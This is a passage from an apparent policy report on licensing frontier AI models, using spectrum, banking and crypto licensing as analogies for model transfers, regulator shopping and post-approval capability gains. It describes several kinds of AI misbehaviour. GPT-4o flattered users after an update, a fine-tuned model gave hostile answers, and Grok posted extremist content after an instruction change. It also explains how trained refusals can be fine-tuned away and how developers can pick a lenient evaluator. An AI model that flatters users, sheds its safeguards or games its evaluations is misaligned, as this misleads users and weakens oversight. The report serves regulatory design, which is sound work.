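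DISH's parent, EchoStar, later gave up much of its own spectrum. SpaceX complained that EchoStar's Dish subsidiary "barely uses" it, and FCC Chairman Brendan Carr threatened in 2025 to revoke the licences, although the previous administration's FCC had extended Dish's build-out deadlines. Ars Technica's *FCC angers small carriers by helping AT&T and Starlink buy EchoStar spectrum* (2026) concluded that Carr had "essentially forced" EchoStar to sell. In August 2025 the company agreed to sell licences to AT&T for about $23 billion. A month later it reached a deal with SpaceX that has since grown to $19.6 billion.

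The FCC (2026) approved both sales on 12 May. It made AT&T build part of its network faster than the usual rules require, and let SpaceX use its new frequencies from satellites, the ground or both. EchoStar also had to set aside $2.4 billion for claims against it. Many of these claims come from companies that own mobile towers. Capacity's *FCC approves $40bn EchoStar spectrum sale to AT&T and SpaceX* (2026) reported that these companies were left with more than $9 billion in unpaid contracts.

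EchoStar's spectrum sale to AT&T has closed, and Broadband Breakfast's *EchoStar, AT&T Close $23 Billion Spectrum Sale* gives 2027 as the expected closing date for its sale to SpaceX. *Dish Satellite TV and Wireless Businesses File for Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (Jewett, 2026) reports that Dish's wireless and satellite television businesses filed for bankruptcy on 30 June 2026. The tower companies worry that other creditors will try to claim the money set aside for them. A judge has released Dish from a commitment to build a nationwide 5G network, according to Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment*. A seller's promises can easily be lost in a transfer unless the regulator binds the new holder to them or secures them with money.

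AT&T began using some of the spectrum before the sale was approved. Under a special authority, it switched on one band at 23,000 sites within weeks of announcing the deal. Customers got faster service early, but refusing the sale would then have meant taking it away from them. An AI authority that let a buyer run a model during the review would face similar pressure to approve the transfer.

### Ligado and a change of use

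The case of Ligado Networks better illustrates what happens when a licence is put to a new use. Its predecessor offered satellite phone service on frequencies close to those of GPS, and the FCC allowed ground transmitters only to supplement that service. The hedge fund Harbinger took over the company in 2010 with the FCC's consent, and the company planned a nationwide ground network. The FCC granted a waiver for the plan in January 2011, on condition that the company first resolve any interference with GPS.

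Manufacturers had designed many GPS receivers assuming that neighbouring signals would come from space and be faint. Tests showed that the much stronger ground signals disrupted these receivers. The FCC moved to withdraw the waiver in February 2012, and the company, by then called LightSquared, filed for bankruptcy three months later.

LightSquared emerged from bankruptcy as Ligado, and in 2020 the FCC unanimously approved a lower-power version of the network over the Defense Department's objections. Ligado never built it commercially. In 2023 it sued the US government for about $39 billion, alleging that the government had in effect taken its spectrum, and in 2025 it filed for bankruptcy again. It planned to let AST SpaceMobile use the frequencies for satellite service, which is close to their original purpose.

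The problem arose even though the FCC had reviewed the new owner and the new use, because other people had come to rely on the old use. Similarly, if a company gives Model M access to its payment systems because M acts only under supervision, a later decision to let M act alone affects that company too. Before permitting a new use, an authority should consult those who depend on the old one and test how the change would affect them.

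### The case for free resale

Many economists think the FCC's controls go too far. In *Comments of 37 Concerned Economists* (2001), Rosston, Hazlett and their co-signatories, including the Nobel laureate Ronald Coase, urged the FCC to drop every licence requirement unrelated to interference or excessive market concentration. They argued that a licence holder should be able to lease out spectrum much as a building's owner rents out space. A holder that can sell or lease idle frequencies loses money by keeping them idle, so a build-out deadline is unnecessary. They also warned that reserving licences for small firms encourages companies to get round the spirit of the rules, as happened in the DISH case 14 years later.

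The evidence on resale is mixed. In *Enabling efficient wireless communications*, Mayo and Wallsten (2010) found that a large amount of US spectrum changes hands each year. They took this as a sign that efforts to encourage trading were working, but cautioned that it did not prove the market efficient. Gomez, Weiss and colleagues call these markets "under-developed and segmented", which makes it hard to value a licence from past sales.

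*Empirical Studies of the Market for Broadband Personal Communications Service Spectrum* (Kavalar, 2014) traced what happened to licences for early digital mobile services. The FCC had reserved some of them for companies with revenues below $125 million. Such a company could potentially sell to a large carrier once it had met its build-out requirement. Large carriers had no reason to build ahead of schedule, but the small companies consistently did so and then immediately sold to the large carriers. Kavalar concluded that resale had undone the auctions' aims, and suggested regulating the resale market instead of restricting who could bid.

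This does not show that phone customers lost out, since the large carriers may have made better use of the frequencies. Free resale tends to move a licence to whoever will pay most for it. That suits a regulator who cares mainly about how much the spectrum gets used, but not one whose approval depended on who the holder was. An AI approval depends heavily on the holder's security and safety practices, and the highest bidder for a dangerous model could be the company least fit to hold it, so the economists' argument is much weaker for AI approvals.

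### Which AI transfers a consent rule can reach

AI models change hands in more ways than licences do, and some of them involve no sale.

| Transfer | Who can run the model afterwards | What a consent rule can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the company | The same company, under a new owner | Stop the sale or set conditions before it closes |
| Sale of the model | The buyer, and the seller if it keeps a copy | Stop it or set conditions, including for the seller's copies |
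| Licensing a copy of the weights | Both companies | Require approval of the second company |
| Hosting by a cloud firm | The developer, on the host's machines | Require approval of the host, though notice may be enough |
| Resale of access | The developer, which answers the reseller's customers | Little, because there may be thousands of resellers |
| Public release of weights | Anyone who downloads them | Stop the release itself, but not later copying |
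| Theft of weights | The thief | Nothing |

The two types of spectrum lease suggest how to treat the cases in the middle of this table. A developer that licenses a copy of M's weights to another company gives up day-to-day control of that copy, as a licence holder does in a de facto transfer lease. The authority should therefore examine the recipient first, and the recipient should answer for what it does with the copy.

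Resale of access is closer to a spectrum manager lease. The developer still runs M and can cut off a reseller, so it makes sense to hold the developer responsible for its resellers and require notice only for the largest ones. But the reseller should have to identify its own customers, because otherwise the developer may see one account where there are 10,000 users.

Hosting is harder to classify. A cloud firm may have no right to use M itself, but its staff could have physical access to the machines that hold the weights. Approving a few hosts in advance would let a developer move M between them by giving notice, while a move to any other host would need consent.

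The FCC's six factors would be useful for AI companies too. An investor with a minority stake might supply all of a developer's computing power, choose its safety chief and decide when it releases models. An authority that looked only at shareholdings would miss this control, along with some deals that transfer no shares. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid to license its models without buying the company. The UK's competition authority still treated the deal as a merger, then cleared it. A consent rule for AI would need a similarly practical definition of control.

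When a model is released publicly, the authority has no particular recipient to examine. It can review the decision to release, but only once, and it has to assume that the recipients will include people it would have rejected. A consent rule can't prevent theft, so the approval has to require good security from the start and a prompt report if someone steals the weights.

### One frequency, two copies

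The main weakness of the comparison is that a frequency, unlike a model's weights, can't be copied. When EchoStar sells a band to AT&T, it has to stop using that band or the two will interfere. AT&T would notice any interference and complain, so the buyer helps to enforce the transfer. When a developer sells M's weights, it can keep a copy that works just as well, and the buyer may never find out.

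This may matter less than it seems, because the law can make the approval exclusive even though the weights are not. The authority could transfer the right to run M to the buyer and make it illegal for the seller to keep running it. That would probably stop an established company from selling a service on its old copy, since customers and competitors would see it. It would do much less about a copy that the seller used privately, or forgot on a backup drive that somebody later stole.

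Revocation has the same problem. If the FCC revokes a spectrum licence, it can assign the frequencies to someone else, and it can detect an illegal transmitter by its signal. An AI authority that revokes M's approval cannot tell from outside whether every copy has been deleted. It could require the holder to keep a register of copies, give the seller a deadline for deleting its own, and send an inspector to the known storage sites. These measures cannot rule out other copies, but an executive who signs a false statement about the copies would at least risk prosecution.

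Copies also make drift more work to track. Suppose M's developer licenses the weights to two companies and all three fine-tune them. The authority must then track three different models derived from one baseline, and a safety patch for one may not work on the others. Each licensed copy therefore needs its own holder and baseline.

Some spectrum rules are unnecessary for AI models because models can be copied. Regulators set build-out deadlines because an unused licence keeps others off the frequency. An unused model doesn't stop anyone from training another, so an AI authority has no reason to make developers use their approvals. It would do better to let unused approvals expire, because safeguards that reviewers tested three years ago may no longer be adequate.

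### Model M's sale under two rules

Suppose an investor agrees on 1 March to buy the company that owns M. The pending FRONTIER Act has its own transfer clause, but this example uses a simpler scheme that borrows the FCC's time limits.

Under a consent rule, the sale cannot close until the authority consents. The investor tells the authority who its owners are, who will run the company and how it will protect the weights. The authority also asks for a current description of M and compares it with the baseline. It discovers the five updates, the hospital's use of M and the unsupervised browser, and can withhold consent until the company switches the browser off. It can also require a review of the latest version and make the investor keep the staff who monitor misuse.

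If all goes well, the authority decides by 22 March. A further review could add 90 days, during which engineers may leave and the company may run short of money. A reorganisation with no real change of control should not have to go through this process, and the FCC lets companies that lease spectrum give notice of comparable changes within 30 days.

Under a notice-only rule, the sale can close on 1 March and the investor has until 31 March to report it. By then the investor may have dismissed the safety staff, but the weights are still on the same servers, and the authority can order the company to restore its safeguards or take M offline. Late notice of a share purchase is a serious drawback but not a disaster, although financial supervisors commonly require advance approval for the purchase of a bank.

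The difference is far greater if a rival buys only the weights. Under a consent rule, the weights stay with the seller until the authority has checked the rival's security and decided what happens to the seller's copy. Under a notice-only rule, the rival can receive the file on 1 March and spend 30 days copying it and training new versions before anyone in government hears of the sale. The authority can then order the rival to delete everything, but it would have to rely on the rival's own count of the copies. Requiring consent before the weights move is worth the delay. The requirement should also cover sales by a bankruptcy court, because the seller then has little money left for security and creditors want the highest price.

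## Choice of regulator and the lesson of financial licences

How well a consent rule protects the public depends on the authority that gives consent, and financial firms often have some choice of authority. An American bank can choose between state and federal supervisors, and a European crypto exchange can get a licence in one country and use it in the rest. Economists have measured how much American supervisors differ, while the European system has led to conflict between national regulators.

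### How an American bank picks its supervisor

A bank needs a charter, or licence to operate. Since 1863, banks have been able to get one from either the federal government or a state. The federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with national charters. State banking departments supervise state-chartered banks, along with either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

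A bank can also change regulators after it is licensed. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) reports that JPMorgan Chase moved its lead bank from a national charter to a state one and back between 1996 and 2010. Charters once differed a good deal in what they let a bank do, but most of those differences have gone. Many commentators therefore think that banks now choose mainly on cost and on the supervisor's expected "accessibility", which state banking departments advertise.

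The OCC and the state departments both rely largely on fees from the banks they supervise. When a bank converts, its old regulator loses that income to the new one. An examiner considering a downgrade for a large bank may know that the bank can take its fees elsewhere.

### One bank, two sets of examiners

A supervisor's leniency is hard to judge from the ratings it gives. If state-supervised banks get better ratings, their examiners may be lenient, or safer banks may prefer state charters. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by using a scheduling rule. Under a 1994 law, state and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, switching every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. The bank doesn't choose whose turn it is, so both sets of examiners should find it in the same health on average.

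The economists used bank examinations from 1996 to 2010, each of which gave the bank an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5 based on its capital, management, earnings and other features. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading more often. The gap was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also tidied their books slightly before a federal examination, so the true gap is probably larger than measured.

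Leniency seems to have done harm. Agarwal and colleagues found more bank failures, and more banks that could not repay government bailout money, in the states whose examiners were softest compared with federal ones. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings, because nobody assigned lenient examiners to states at random. State examiners were softer where unemployment was high, and high unemployment also causes bank failures. But the economists found the same pattern for individual banks. The wider the gap between a bank's state and federal ratings, the more likely the bank was to fail later.

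In its published version, *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) found no support for the theory that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job there. Differences in leniency had more to do with concern for the local economy and, to some extent, with a lack of resources. An AI authority could easily face the same pressure if the developer it reviews is a major local employer.

The rotation also weakened the stricter supervisor's influence. Federal and state examiners had previously both overseen a bank in every period, and supervision became significantly more lenient once they took turns. Adding a second reviewer to an AI scheme therefore won't make it stricter if the two reviewers alternate.

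### Banks that switched

The rotation study shows that supervisors differ, and banks appear to take the difference into account. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' decisions to enter or relocate to a state were related to how lenient its examiners were. Marcelo Rezende, a Federal Reserve economist, found that banks that changed charters received better ratings from their new supervisors than similar banks those supervisors already oversaw.

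By contrast, earlier work by Richard Rosen of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago found that banks that changed supervisors in the 1980s and 1990s generally earned higher returns afterwards, without a clear rise in risk. Both findings can be true, since a bank may switch because its business has changed or because its examiner has found a problem, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

The best-known switch of regulator came in March 2007, when Countrywide, then the largest mortgage lender in the United States, exchanged its national bank charter for a thrift (savings institution) charter. Its supervision moved from the OCC and the Federal Reserve to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which was funded by fees from thrifts and had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide had a legitimate reason to move, because the OTS specialised in mortgage lenders and could supervise both the bank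 and its parent. But the housing market was already weakening, and in January 2008 Countrywide agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. The OTS had supervised it for only ten months by then, so it cannot have caused most of the bad loans.

Washington Mutual is better evidence against the OTS, which had supervised the thrift for years and got 12–15% of its revenue from it. The thrift's collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history. Agarwal and colleagues report that a congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on delayed corrective action resulting from inconsistent oversight by the OTS and the FDIC. In the same year, an OTS official let IndyMac, another failing thrift, backdate $18 million of new capital so that it still looked healthy on paper. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS, and other federal agencies took over its work the next year.

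Competition for fees did not cause all of this. The OCC supervised Citigroup's main bank and the Federal Reserve supervised its parent, but Citigroup still needed a very large rescue.

### Malta and the European passport

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied in full since December 2024. A crypto company needs authorisation from only one member state's regulator to offer its services throughout the EU, an arrangement called passporting. Regulators in the other countries are notified but cannot repeat the review. A company that expects difficulty with the French regulator can therefore apply in another member state and still sell in France.

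In April 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, opened a review of how Malta had licensed a crypto company that ESMA did not name. The main finding in the summary ESMA published in July, according to Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations*, was that the authorisation should have been more thorough, because material issues were still unresolved when Malta granted the licence. BusinessNow.mt reported that these issues concerned the business plan, conflicts of interest, governance, computer systems and controls against money laundering. According to Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation*, the reviewers wrote that it was "unclear" why Malta had not used the process to make the company fix key deficiencies before licensing it.

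The criticism is fair, because a regulator has the most influence over a company just before it grants the licence. Afterwards the company has customers in a dozen countries, and withdrawing the licence would hurt them too. An AI authority loses influence in the same way if it approves a model while promising to settle the details of its safeguards later.

Malta did better on the rest of the review, fully meeting expectations for staff and resources and largely meeting them for supervision after licensing. Christopher Buttigieg, the regulator's head of supervision, told BusinessNow.mt that Malta had started with over 180 crypto companies registered under its earlier law and licensed only 13. The regulator, the MFSA (2025), stressed in a statement that it was "largely meeting expectations" overall. ESMA examined only one company's file, and nobody has compared Malta's decisions with another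 country's on the same applicant, the way the bank economists did. The review therefore shows that one licence came too early, but it can't show how far Malta is from the European average.

In September 2025 the French, Austrian and Italian authorities complained of "major differences" in supervision and called for ESMA to supervise the largest companies directly, which they said was the only way to avoid "opportunistic choices between countries" (AMF, *The French, Austrian and Italian markets authorities call for a stronger European framework*, 2025). The head of the AMF, the French regulator, spoke of "regulatory shopping" and warned that France might refuse other countries' passports (Sandmark, *France May Block EU licensed Crypto Firms as Regulators Seek Greater Oversight*, 2025). MiCA allows a host country to take precautionary measures, but the passport would have little effect if every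 country used them freely.

In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed moving all authorised crypto companies to ESMA, but in October 2026 member states' finance ministers agreed a position under which only the most significant cross-border companies would move immediately (The Brussels Times, *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment*, 2026). According to Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, that would be an estimated ten to fifteen companies, and national regulators could still pause most decisions by ESMA's new executive board. The European Central Bank backed ESMA supervision in November (CryptoDesk, *La BCE veut placer les grandes plateformes crypto sous la supervision de l’ESMA*, 2026).

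In December, a committee of the European Parliament voted 38 to 8 to back central supervision, again only for significant crypto companies, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes* (2026). Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the final law, and until they do, a company's home country decides.

### FTX bought its licences

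A company can avoid choosing a regulator by buying a business that already has a licence. FTX, a crypto exchange that ran its main international business from the Bahamas, did this repeatedly in 2021 and 2022. It bought LedgerX, a US derivatives exchange and clearing house, then a registered exchange in Japan, a licensed financial firm in Australia, and an investment firm in Cyprus whose licence gave it access to the rest of the EU. Reuters reported in November 2022 that, according to FTX's own documents, its acquisitions for regulatory purposes cost about $2 billion. FTX collapsed that month with roughly $8 billion of its customers' money missing.

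The regulators had different powers over these purchases. The US derivatives regulator could not veto the LedgerX deal. In Australia, FTX did not have to apply for a licence because it bought a company that already held one. The Cypriot regulator did have to assess the buyer, as EU law requires for investment firms, and it allowed the purchase. A rule requiring consent to a purchase therefore helps only if the regulator examines the buyer closely, and a buyer that can choose among targets in several countries will probably avoid the regulators that do.

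The licences did some good where their conditions applied. LedgerX had to keep customers' money separate from its own, and it stayed solvent and out of FTX's bankruptcy. Customers in Japan, where the law also required separation, could withdraw their money from February 2023. Most customers elsewhere had accounts with the main exchange, which these licences did not cover. FTX had nevertheless used the licences to present itself as unusually well regulated.

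Something similar could happen to Model M, the hypothetical coding assistant. A company with an untested model, N, could buy M's small developer, keep the approved name and gradually route customers' requests to N. This may be legal if the approval names only the developer. The authority can prevent it by tying the approval to M's weights and by assessing any buyer before the sale closes. It should also forbid the buyer to advertise M's approval as if it covered the buyer's other models.

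### The case for competing regulators

Defenders of American dual banking argue that choice improves supervision because state examiners know local conditions, banks need a way to leave a "tyrannical" or politically motivated supervisor, and competing agencies will drop pointless rules. History gives this view some support. In the 1970s a Massachusetts savings bank won the right under state law to offer what was in effect a current account that paid interest, which federal rules prevented elsewhere. Customers liked it, and in 1980 Congress allowed such accounts nationwide.

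The evidence weighs against the argument that state examiners gave higher ratings because they had better local knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues found that the banks state examiners favoured were more likely to fail, whereas those banks should have done well if the higher ratings reflected better knowledge. State examiners were also most lenient, compared with federal ones, when the local economy was weak, which is when a bank most needs a strict examination.

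The argument that regulated firms need a way to leave a bad regulator is harder to dismiss, and Rosen's results lend it some support. A developer stuck with one hostile or incompetent AI authority would have a real grievance, but a right of appeal would address it without letting every developer choose its reviewer.

Competition between regulators works best when the people who gain from leniency also bear the harm it causes. A state that regulates a bank leniently keeps the jobs, while a national insurance fund covers the losses if the bank fails. Washington Mutual's failure would have emptied that fund if JPMorgan Chase had not taken over the bank's assets. Most of the people put at risk by a dangerous AI model may live far outside the territory of the regulator that approved it, so the case for competition is weaker than in banking.

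### Four remedies

Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act is aimed at banks that switch charters to escape supervisory action. A bank under a formal enforcement order, or under an informal agreement about a significant supervisory problem, generally cannot convert between a national and a state charter. It may still convert if the new supervisor sends the old one a plan for dealing with the problem and the old one does not object within 30 days. A bank that applies to convert must also tell its current federal supervisor, which has to warn the new one about any investigation likely to lead to an order soon.

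This is a good rule, and it would be easy to copy for AI. A developer with an open safety finding could not change reviewers until it had dealt with the finding, and its file would then go to the new reviewer. But the ban starts only once a supervisor has acted, so a bank that expects trouble can still leave early, and the rule probably would not have stopped Countrywide from doing so.

Cooperation between home and host regulators became urgent after the Bank of Credit and Commerce International collapsed in 1991. Its holding company was in Luxembourg and one of its main subsidiaries was in the Cayman Islands, but it ran much of its business from London, and no regulator saw the whole group. The EU then required financial firms to keep their head office in the country that licensed them, and told regulators to reject applicants that had clearly chosen a country to evade stricter standards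 in another. These rules are effective against shell companies, but less so against a company willing to move some real staff to the lenient country.

Peer review is gentler. After ESMA's report, Malta set itself a deadline of the end of September 2025 to carry out all the recommendations, which suggests embarrassment has some effect, but ESMA could not take back the licence. The Commission's proposal would let ESMA suspend a company's cross-border business after a serious infringement and require national regulators to correct serious failings, according to Bird & Bird's *European Commission introduces Market Integration and Supervision Package*.

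A single supervisor removes the choice of regulator. The European Central Bank has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014, partly for this reason. But a single supervisor's mistakes apply everywhere. Britain had a single financial regulator in 2007, and it did too little about the lender Northern Rock's heavy dependence on market funding before that funding dried up in August.

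Central supervision of only the largest companies also creates a boundary, and companies can try to stay on the side they prefer. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission proposes legislative package aimed at market integration and EU level supervision* (2025) explains a similar boundary in the Commission's original plan for crypto. Firms such as banks, which can offer crypto services without a separate crypto licence, would stay with their national regulator unless those services became their main activity. Someone would have to notice that change, so the boundary creates its own scope drift problem.

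### Where an AI developer can shop today

AI developers in the United States cannot yet choose a state regulator the way banks can choose a charter. More than one state's disclosure law can apply to the same company, so complying with the mildest does not excuse it from the others. Developers could shop for the most lenient state if Congress let one state's approval count nationwide. Federal preemption, an issue in the pending FRONTIER Act, would instead end the differences between states, and could raise or lower standards depending on the federal rule.

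In Europe, the Commission enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, so their developers cannot choose a lenient member state. Makers of some high-risk systems, such as certain medical products, have more choice. They need a certificate from a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. They can choose the assessor, and a certificate issued in one member state is valid in all the others, an arrangement similar to the crypto passport.

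Countries do not recognise each other's approvals of frontier models, and few issue any. Government AI institutes from several countries have run joint tests, but a test result does not authorise a model's release. If countries do adopt mutual recognition, they would be wise to start by accepting each other's evidence rather than each other's decisions. The United States and the EU already rely on each other's inspections of drug factories while deciding separately which drugs to approve. An AI authority could likewise accept a foreign laboratory's measurements of a model and still refuse to approve it.

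### When the developer picks the evaluator

Shopping already exists in private evaluation, where developers decide which outside groups test their models, when, and with how much access. Frontier developers have agreed to hire auditors under their accord with the White House, and this will probably extend the practice.

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can get a model approved that should fail, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose an authority will not approve model M if it scores above 55 on a test of hacking ability. Five honest evaluators use slightly different methods and get 52, 58, 61, 64 and 65. The average is 60, so M should fail. But if the developer can try all five and submit only one report, it will submit the one with the score of 52, which is below the limit.

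An evaluator that depends on a few large developers for income has much the same reason to be lenient as the Office of Thrift Supervision had with Washington Mutual. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many securities with the top rating later defaulted. Refusing payment helps, but an evaluator that works for free still needs the developer's permission to test its next model. The developer can also narrow the assignment. An evaluator hired to test a model as a supervised coding tool has no reason to find out how the model behaves when it uses a browser unsupervised.

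The best evidence on how to fix this comes from industrial pollution. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 of these factories, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For about half, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of the readings checked again. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions.

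The researchers introduced these changes together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Checking an AI evaluation is also harder than checking a chimney. Two competent teams can disagree about what M can do, because the result depends on how much effort each puts into drawing the ability out.

Developers have some good reasons to want to choose their evaluator. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, and an evaluator with poor security could leak the weights or pass secrets to a rival. An authority can meet these concerns by keeping a list of qualified evaluators and letting the developer object to one for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest. It would then assign one of the rest at random and pay it from a levy on all developers. With only three or four names on the list, random assignment will not achieve much independence, and the authority would need enough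 expertise to repeat some of the tests itself.

The rules also have to cover reviews after approval. If M's developer can hire a new evaluator for each update, it can drop the one that knows M best as soon as that evaluator raises a concern. The developer should have to disclose every evaluation it commissioned, including any it stopped early. A new evaluator should receive its predecessor's full file and measure M against the approved baseline.

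## How a model gains abilities after it has been approved

Even an evaluator that the developer did not pick can only test a model in a particular setup, and the setup can change the result a lot. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score in November 2026, according to *Results*, a list from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. On the foundation's standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

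The two setups differ in what the model can retain. The standard setup gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. According to ARC Prize, the adapted setup uses memory features that the model's developer designed. These features keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories.

This 30-point gap shows how wrong a baseline can be. OpenAI builds the same kind of memory into its own products, so an authority that tested Astra on the standard setup and recorded 70.3% would have approved a weaker system than the one customers were using. For the same reason, the gap is not itself a gain after release.

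*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques for improving a finished model. It estimates that most of them improve a model more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, although fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training. By that estimate, Model M could perform like a model trained with over 1.5×10^27 operations while its official count stayed close to 3×10^26.

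The table lists the main kinds of change, starting with those closest to the weights, and shows whether comparing M's current file with the approved one would reveal each kind. The costs are rough estimates.

| Change | Cost | Who can make it | Would comparing weights reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Thousands to many millions of dollars | The developer | Yes, but not its effect |
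| Fine-tuning by others | From a few dollars | Customers, if the developer offers it, or anyone with the weights | Only if the authority sees the altered copy |
| Merging | Almost nothing | Anyone with the weights of two related models | Only if the authority sees the merged copy |
| Distillation | From tens of dollars | Anyone who can collect a stronger model's answers | Only in the model that learns |
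| Removal of safeguards | Little, compared with training | The developer, or anyone with the weights | Only for safeguards inside the weights |
| New system instructions | Minutes of work | The developer and business customers | No |
| New tools and memory | From an afternoon's programming | The developer and customers | No |
| More computation per answer | A higher bill per request | The developer and customers | No |
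| Many copies working together | A higher bill per task | The developer and customers | No |
| Release of weights | Almost nothing | The developer, or a thief | No, because the file is the same |

### Further training by the developer

Developers keep training a model after release to fix faults, add recent knowledge or improve a skill. They show it new examples, or let it attempt tasks and reward the better attempts. Only the developer can do this to a hosted model, and the developer may do so every few weeks.

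OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, shows how much a routine update can change a model's behaviour. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

In its later account, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked helpful. One was a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company thought had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. Its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users gave good results. Some expert testers had said the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery, and the company went ahead with the release.

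GPT-4o had not become more capable, so a review that looked only for new abilities would have missed the problem too. Comparing weights would have flagged the update, but it would also have flagged every harmless update before it. If M's developer converted the weights to a more compact number format to save money, nearly the whole file would change, even though M's answers might barely differ.

### Fine-tuning by customers and attackers

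Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own examples. The customer never receives the weights, but gets a private version that may behave quite differently from the approved one. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, used OpenAI's commercial service to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting version gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original gave none. The effect was strong on these questions, so 20% is not a typical rate. Still, a customer could cause such a change by accident, so the developer would need to test customers' versions as well as its own.

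OpenAI has made the most thorough public attempt to find out how dangerous fine-tuning could make a model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking before it released the model's weights in August 2025. The researchers assumed an attacker who had expert staff and perhaps millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

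In biology, the altered model improved on many tests and generally beat other open-weight models, although it remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On a set of outside tests, it performed about as well as o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. The extra training made little difference in hacking. Scores on professional-level contests rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and without hints the model solved none of the exercises that simulated an attack on a whole network.

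Wallace and colleagues thought hacking scores barely moved because the model mostly failed at general skills, such as managing its time and using tools, which OpenAI had already trained heavily. That is a plausible reason to expect fine-tuning to add little to a well-trained model, and more to one whose developer has held something back. But their data sets were small and their scaffolding simple, so a better-equipped team might have achieved larger gains. OpenAI also wanted to release the model it was testing, gpt-oss, which is far behind the models of late 2026.

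### Merging and distillation

Merging combines the weights of two models, often by averaging them, and works best when both descend from the same original. It needs no further training, so someone with an ordinary workstation can combine one model's medical knowledge with another's coding skill. Hammoud and colleagues (2024) found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that popular merging methods passed on a poorly safeguarded model's faults along with its expertise.

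Distillation trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open-weight model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers also made it reason for longer. The first gain was large and cost very little money. The second amounts to two more correct answers, since the competition had only 30 questions.

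A competitor can distil M by training a small model on its answers. This passes some of M's abilities to a model that may be too small to need approval, and a check on M alone would miss it because M itself hasn't changed. M's developer can also distil in the other direction, by teaching M with a stronger model that it uses only internally. By comparing weights, the authority could tell that M had changed, but not where its new skill came from.

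### Removal of safeguards

Some safeguards are trained into the model's weights, so that the model refuses certain requests. Others are separate programs that screen requests and answers. A developer can switch off one of these programs in minutes, and the weights would still match the approved file.

Safeguards trained into a model have proved easy to remove for anyone who has a copy of its weights. Wallace and colleagues used additional training to cut gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0%, and the model did about as well as before on a general science test. More than a year later, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still describes off-the-shelf safeguards as typically failing across the range of changes that someone with the weights can make. It calls resistance to this tampering one of the central open technical problems for open-weight models.

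An authority should therefore give little credit for trained refusals if it expects the weights to leave the developer's servers. Refusals deserve more credit in a hosted model because customers cannot retrain it without the developer's help, although some will find wording that gets around the refusals.

### New system instructions

System instructions are text the developer places before each conversation to set the model's role and manner. A business customer can usually add its own. Changing these instructions is free, and the changes take effect immediately.

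A few lines of instructions can change how a chatbot behaves, as an incident at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation and bypassed its review process. The company promised to publish the instructions and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers day and night.

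In July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the code around the bot. The update was live for 16 hours and added old instructions telling Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct and to reflect the tone of the posts it answered, some of which were extremist. xAI stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. This shows that an authority can learn little from a model's weights about how a deployed bot will behave.

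The two incidents also call for different rules. A rule requiring the company to approve each change internally would have covered the May incident if the staff had obeyed it. In July, the company made the change itself and apparently did not foresee the effect, so only a test of the whole system or a slow release to a few users was likely to catch that effect.

### New tools and memory

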